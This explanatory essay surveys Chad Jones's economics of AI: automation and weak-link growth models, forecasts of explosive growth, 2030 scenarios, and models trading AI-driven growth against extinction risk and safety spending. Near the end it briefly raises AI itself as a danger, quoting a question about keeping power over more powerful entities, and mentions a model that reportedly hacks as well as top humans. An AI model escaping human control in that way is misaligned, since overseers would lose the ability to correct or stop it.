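In 2016 Jones was at a conference in Toronto where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the computing methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Jones said he was there "by chance" in a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up for Stanford GSB. According to University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence*, the audience gave Hinton and two other AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, a standing ovation. Gans, an economist who was also there, recalls that nobody on stage disputed Hinton's remark about radiologists.

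Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, and they earn more. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since conceded that he was too quick and thought too narrowly about reading images. Jones explains the mistake by treating a job as a bundle of ten or twenty tasks. If AI reads the easy scans, the radiologist has more time for the hard ones and becomes more valuable. Wages are at risk when AI can do every task in the bundle, because the worker then has to move to a second-best job.

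Within about a year of Hinton's remark, Jones had written a paper on AI with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones for an NBER conference, though he doesn't say that the remark led him to work on AI. The paper appeared in 2019 as a chapter in a book that Gans co-edited.

### Automation before AI

In that chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", Jones and his co-authors treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago with machines such as the spinning jenny. This let them use economic history to constrain their guesses about the future.

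They started from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Production consists of many tasks. People do some of them, and once someone has automated a task, a machine can do it instead. Total output is then:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

This resembles Solow's equation, except that α is now the share of tasks that machines do. Income per person grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 1 percent and machines go from doing a third of the tasks to doing half, growth rises from 1.5 to 2 percent, and the share of income that goes to the machines' owners rises from a third to half. By this equation, two centuries of automation should have steadily raised both growth and capital's share of income, but both were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

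To explain this, Jones and his co-authors turned to William Baumol's "cost disease". When an industry becomes very productive, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as they have with food. Spending shifts towards things that are hard to improve, which hold back the growth of the whole economy. Automation therefore raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks, but also lowers it by making the tasks they already do cheaper. These effects can cancel out, leaving growth steady and capital's share well below 100 percent even when machines do nearly everything.

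### When growth explodes

Growth is explosive when its rate itself keeps rising. To see when AI could cause that, suppose machines carry a weight of β in research and people carry the rest. With λ equal to 1, Jones's idea equation becomes:

new ideas per year = δ × K^β × L^(1−β) × A^φ

If a growing economy still needs workers to make goods, and A raises the productivity of labour as in Solow's model, capital per worker eventually grows in proportion to A. More ideas therefore lead to more research machines, which lead to more ideas. If the population is constant, substituting A for K and dividing by A shows that the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^(β+φ−1). Growth explodes if β + φ is greater than 1.

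With φ at −2, the value Jones uses for the whole economy, that can't happen even if machines do all the research (β = 1), because finding ideas gets harder too quickly. With φ at 0.8, his estimate for computer chips, a β of just over 0.2 would be enough.

The result is different if machines also make all the goods, including more machines, because output then no longer depends on a limited supply of workers. Better ideas make machines multiply faster, and more machines find more ideas. In the model, output becomes infinite in finite time for either value of φ, which economists call a singularity. Real output can't be infinite, so the result means that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

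The equation above assumes that more machines can always make up for a shortage of people in research. If some research steps need a person and have no good substitute, they can prevent the explosion.

### Weak links

Jones had already used this idea in "Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development", a 2011 article about why some countries are so poor. A factory buys inputs from other firms, such as parts, power and transport, worth about half the value of its output. If every firm becomes 1 percent more productive, each also benefits from its suppliers' improvement, and output eventually rises by about 2 percent. In the same way, unreliable electricity or a bad port harms the firms that rely on it and then their customers. Jones called the inputs that a firm can't easily replace weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Michael Kremer had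 made a related argument in 1993, in a theory partly inspired by the failed rubber seal, or O-ring, that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Below 1, the economy needs some of every task. Suppose all tasks matter equally and people and machines produce one unit of each. Output is then:

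Y = (average of y^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y is the amount of each task. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task that becomes free and unlimited contributes zero to the average. If a share s of tasks becomes unlimited while the others stay as they were, the average falls from 1 to 1−s, and output rises by the factor:

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Output rises by 19 percent when s is one half and σ is 0.2. Taylor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* gives the same figure in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). He takes it from Jones's illustration of what would happen if AI replaced all cognitive labour and such labour made up half of the economy's inputs.

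The 19 percent figure is very sensitive to its assumptions, including the value of σ and the assumption that the people who used to do the free tasks add nothing elsewhere. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, twice as much of each remaining task would get done, and output would rise by 138 percent.

| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.2 | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.5 | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.2, if freed workers and equipment move |
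|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 18 |

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only slightly richer on any of these assumptions. If half the economy's output became unlimited and free, the gain would depend heavily on which assumption is right. The 19 percent is best read as the gain before anyone has changed jobs. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no weak links, and making any task unlimited would make output unlimited.

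### What Jones expects

Jones used weak links to reconcile two stories about the next 25 to 30 years. In the first, which he associates with Silicon Valley, AI automates software engineering and then helps design better AI. This leads to billions of remote workers that exist only as software, and they design robots capable of physical work. Once machines can do everything a person can, growth explodes. In the podcast interview that McDowell wrote up, Jones said he sees no reason why this couldn't happen within 25 years.

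The other possibility is that growth continues at its usual rate. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones suspects that each of these technologies kept growth going just as earlier ones were running out of improvements, and AI might only do the same.

Jones expects something in between. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. In the working-paper version of his article, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth will speed up a great deal only when machines take over the vast majority of such tasks. If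 that eventually happens, he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year. He no longer considers the 2 percent trend a good guide to the next 30 years.

### Putting numbers on the delay

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford GSB, set out to measure how much past growth came from automation, and used the answer to simulate the future. They studied the American private business sector as a whole and individual industries, including agriculture, motor vehicles, retail trade and computers. The NBER released their paper, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), on 23 November.

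In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch saves nothing at first, but gains come in later years because machines improve at a task much faster than people do. In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti concluded that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, most of the productivity growth in American business since then would not have happened, even though machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did.

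They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which tasks firms automated in which year, because official statistics don't show this. They call this a "heroic measurement", and I would trust it less than any other part of the paper, because a mistake about the speed of past automation would carry over into the forecasts. They also had to assume that the tasks firms automate next are ones where labour costs more than average.

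To look ahead, they added a feedback loop to the model. New ideas improve machines, so firms and laboratories automate more tasks, which produces more ideas. They ran it at two speeds, one based on the history of the whole business sector and the other on the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. In the March draft, growth accelerated in both cases, but it exploded only once machines had taken over the last weak links.

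In the same podcast interview, five months before the NBER released the paper, Jones said that growth in many of the simulations eventually passed 30 percent a year, but that the acceleration would hardly be noticeable for about 75 years. That is hard to reconcile with his view that much faster growth could arrive within 25 years. The most likely explanation is that he doesn't consider simulations based on past automation conclusive about AI.

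In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, the commentator Neely (2026) picks out an example from the paper that helps show why the gains are so slow. Tenfold higher productivity in tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent. In the model, only human tasks are weak links, but Jones accepts that land and natural resources might be too. If so, automating every job would not remove all the limits.

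### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones has been at Anthropic since June, and he worked there on a model with a much shorter horizon. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculated how different rates of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. They did not assign probabilities to their three scenarios. The shares of income below come from the public version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* Workers now receive about 60 percent of income.

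| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Workers' share of income in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 45.2% |

In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the extreme one, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy is growing 15 percent a year. Nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) is then unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher, because AI raises the value of work that only people can do.

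The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, how far it would replace workers instead of helping them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job. With the median answers as inputs, the model produces a result close to the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. These results describe public expectations and are not evidence that those expectations are correct.

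Jones's theory supplies the part of the model that covers research, yet faster discovery adds surprisingly little to labour productivity, well under 1 percent by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. This is because extra research raises the stock of ideas only gradually, and laboratories still need people for physical work. But the model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as probably a lower bound, and more than one economist who reviewed a draft thought it might be too low.

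They also left out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Other omissions include catastrophic risks, political responses, business cycles and trouble in financial markets. Workers in the model differ only in whether they have a job and which of the two groups of occupations they belong to, so the model can't show who bears the cost of job losses.

The scenarios use a σ of 0.5, while Jones and Tonetti assume a lower value. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Economists don't yet know how much weak links limit output, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth depends on this.

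### Too slow or too fast?

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but think GDP will respond only after long delays. They disagree with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among others, who has said that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Jones, who is paid by Anthropic, is closer to Moll and Imas than to Amodei, and the simulations he described in June produced slower growth than their baseline.

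The data so far fit almost any of these views. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on American productivity growth still appeared small, and that most firms were using it lightly or not at all. Jones would predict slow adoption, but the early years of a much faster growth path could look the same.

Other forecasters think he is far too cautious. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and judged that most were unlikely to be decisive. Their main argument builds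 on Jones's own theory, in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas raise output. Higher output does not automatically bring more people, but an economy can use it to make more AI workers, which can then produce more ideas. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but did not conclude that anyone should be highly confident of it.

The most direct challenge, which comes partly from one of Jones's colleagues, is *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and others, including Anton Korinek. It models research in several sectors, where better technology in one helps research in the others and higher output funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks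 did not prevent this if automation spread through the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on history, while Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent progress in AI, which has been much faster. History is the safer guide to how firms adopt machines, but it includes no technology that could improve itself.

Jones's example of a human weak link is choosing which hypothesis to test, but it may not remain one for long. In the podcast interview, he looked ahead to a time when AI is better than he is at writing down growth models. But in biology or materials science, someone still has to grow the cells or make the sample, even if better choices of experiment shorten the work.

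## Why did he take up AI's risk to human survival, and what did he conclude?

Jones had worked on the value of life for more than fifteen years before he applied that work to AI. In "The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending" (2007), he and Robert Hall asked why the share of income Americans spent on health rose from about 5 percent in 1950 to about 15 percent in 2000. They concluded that this was a sensible response to getting richer. A second car adds little to the life of someone who already has one, but an extra year of life gives that person another year to enjoy everything they have. Hall and Jones projected that the best share to spend on health would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

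In "Life and Growth", which he first posted in 2008 and published in 2016, Jones extended the argument to technology. Some inventions, such as vaccines, save lives, while others, such as engineered viruses, endanger them. If the value of life rises faster than consumption, a rich society should accept slower growth in exchange for safety. In some cases the best growth rate of consumption falls to zero.

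This work found readers among longtermists, who give great weight to people in the distant future. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) recalled that "Life and Growth" was the first paper on growth theory he read and the basis for his own work on existential risk, the chance of an event that kills everyone or permanently ends human civilisation. He suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires.

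### Forty years or none

Jones turned to AI out of curiosity, according to *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024). The people building AI were saying it could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Jones thought both might well be true, since an AI able to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. He did some rough calculations and was surprised by the result.

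Jones developed these calculations into a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. Consumption then rises by a factor of e^(0.10T), and the chance of survival is e^(−0.01T).

To compare the two, Jones needed a price for life. He used the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. American regulators put it at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. Call this ratio v. When v is 6, a 1 percent chance of extinction costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, and another year of AI adds 10 percent, so society should carry on. But v rises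 as people get richer. Society should stop when:

v = growth rate / risk = 10% / 1% = 10

How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure by risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds as much utility as the last. Then v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, and it reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times as high (e^4). When risk aversion is 2, v rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 much sooner.

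| Risk aversion | Years of AI | Consumption multiplies by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Economists often use logarithmic utility, which here implies accepting a one-in-three chance of killing everybody. In his San Francisco Fed seminar, Jones said there was "no way" he would take that gamble, and that he had learned from the result that his own preferences were not logarithmic.

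If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, growth divided by risk is 5. That is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever row of the table applies. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". The model is useful for showing how the answer depends on them, but nobody can measure the risk well enough to know whether AI should run for 40 years or not at all.

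### If AI also prolongs life

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI. The model calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction worth accepting, so it doesn't require a guess at the actual risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
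|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If risk aversion is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies little risk to human survival, because utility then has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, with risk aversion of 2, a year of life at today's American living standards is worth 6 and a year of unlimited wealth is worth 7. Ordinary growth would also bring people closer to that ceiling, but more slowly.

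Longer lives have no such ceiling. The model discounts the future by 2 percent a year, half of it because people might die. If AI halves mortality, the discount rate falls to 1.5 percent and the future is worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25 percent chance of losing everything. Jones told the seminar that he had thought of himself as perhaps a "half a percent person", and that this result made him wonder whether he should accept 25 percent. (The cutoffs he quoted there for growth alone, 2 percent and half a percent, are lower than the working paper's 4.9 and 1.9.)

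The 25 percent depends on dangerous AI being the only way to get the cures. In the same seminar, Jones pointed to AlphaFold as an alternative. Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes helps medical research without being a general intelligence, and he thinks more AI of that kind would probably be safer. If narrow systems can deliver much of the reduction in mortality, dangerous AI adds less benefit, and less risk is worth taking for it.

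Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With risk aversion of 3, a much lower discount rate and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 0.9 percent if mortality stays the same, because the future that could be lost is worth more. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. The lower death rate brings the discount rate almost to zero, which makes the future with AI eleven times as valuable as the future without it. In that example, a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births is fixed and lifespans double, and the acceptable risk is 50 percent. The results vary so much with the assumptions that there is reason not to base policy on any of them.

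### Who gets to choose?

In both models, one decision-maker acts for everybody. The blogger harsimony, in *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* (2024), keeps the assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI but calls it "a big if". Jones agrees that this assumption does not describe the present. He told Gilson that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poor people may too, because extra income is worth more to them. With logarithmic utility and a 2 percent yearly risk, Americans on average incomes should refuse the AI, but anyone who consumes less than about 37 percent of the American average, which includes most of humanity, should want it.

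In the seminar Jones described the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each leader reasons that the others would go on if it stopped alone, so stopping would achieve nothing, and that it is better for a careful company to win. All of them might prefer to slow down together. Jones proposes taxing the chips that companies use to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. He had in mind a tax of ten times the price, because buyers would hardly notice 10 percent. To those who say that China would race ahead, he replies that negotiators know how to handle a contest between two countries, as they did with nuclear weapons, and that outside inspectors could check whether both were taxing chips. That seems optimistic, since the two governments would first have to agree on the danger. He still included the chip tax in his slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, shortly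 before he joined a company that would have to pay it.

Another objection is that society could delay using AI instead of either using it now or giving it up. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), written for effective altruists, added the option of pausing for safety work while the economy keeps growing without AI. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden later found an error in the code for the best length of pause; with the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases. Jones had noted in his own conclusion that he left out the option of delay, and wrote that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

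Jones noted that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, and for them the acceptable risks would be lower.

### What safety is worth

In late 2024 Jones gave o1 Pro, an OpenAI model, a problem about the best population size that had taken him a couple of hours at his whiteboard. The model solved it in five minutes. He says this made him realise that AI was changing much faster than he had thought. He moved on to the more practical question of how much society should spend on making advanced AI safer if companies are going to build it anyway.

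In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with the same $10 million. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that sum comes to at least 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He admits that nobody showed that 4 percent was the right response to Covid, although a model he built with Hall and Pete Klenow in 2020 implied that people would have paid far more to avoid the pandemic.

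These sums are the most that people should pay to remove a danger completely. The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys, which Jones had to guess. In his baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In the March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

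The 15.8 percent figure does not fit the draft's assumptions. Spending that share of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, while cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equation appears to compare the full benefit with one year's payments instead of ten. With all ten years counted, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline case, about 8 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk, and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk.

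So very large spending is justified only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline or the money reduces it more effectively than he assumed. A higher risk is plausible. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, though the question was not specifically about the next ten years. In the abstract of the revised paper, published as a book chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

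Jones's baseline gives no weight to people not yet born, which longtermists might object to. He left them out on purpose, to show that even selfish people should want to pay. Adding a future population the size of today's nearly doubles his baseline figure. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, give a political reason for the same choice. They argue that taking concern for all future people seriously would justify extreme sacrifices by the living, which a democratic government can't demand, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do now.

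In his talks, Jones proposes less spending than his model implies. He suggests $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of American GDP, and guesses that AI companies together spend about $1 billion on safety. At $10 million a life, ten years of this spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of every American dying by about 0.03 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody knows whether the spending would achieve it. When Jones raised the question of what the $100 billion would buy, he answered, "Clearly, I don't know", then suggested that safety researchers could use more computing power.

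### Faster harm

For a while, weak links made Jones less worried. He reasoned that if tasks AI can't do hold back its benefits for decades, they might hold back its dangers too. When he and Christopher Tonetti presented their simulations in an online talk, Princeton's summary listed existential risk among the problems that a 75-year delay might give humanity time to solve.

He has since changed his mind. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* he argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because an attacker has to break only one link. The formula for weak links shows this imbalance in an economy with twenty equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Output rises by 1.3 percent if one task becomes free and unlimited, but falls by 79 percent if one task is cut by 90 percent and nothing can replace it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain is 5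 percent and the loss is 31 percent.

In the podcast interview that McDowell wrote up in June 2026, about three weeks before Jones began his leave at Anthropic, Jones called himself "more nervous than the average economist" about catastrophe. He said he was probably more worried than a year earlier, partly because Anthropic's model Mythos seemed to him able to hack computers as well as the best humans. He expected the next five years to be pivotal.

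He worries about two kinds of disaster. In one, someone uses AI to do harm, for example by designing a virus deadlier than Ebola that spreads for a month before anyone shows symptoms. The world has survived nuclear weapons so far partly because few people can launch them, and Jones doubts that it would be as lucky if eight billion people could each do that much damage. In the other, the AI itself is the danger. He compares it to an alien spacecraft on its way to Earth, and likes to quote a question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "How do we retain power over entities more powerful than us, forever?"

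Weak links help explain large-scale damage much better than human extinction, the outcome his two earlier papers put a price on. Breaking a single link in the banks or the power grid could do enormous damage, but it would be unlikely to kill everyone. An attacker also depends on a chain of tasks, and failure at any step can stop the attack. Someone who wants to release a new virus, for example, may need a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as a design. Hacking needs far fewer physical steps, so it is the more convincing of his examples for the next few years.
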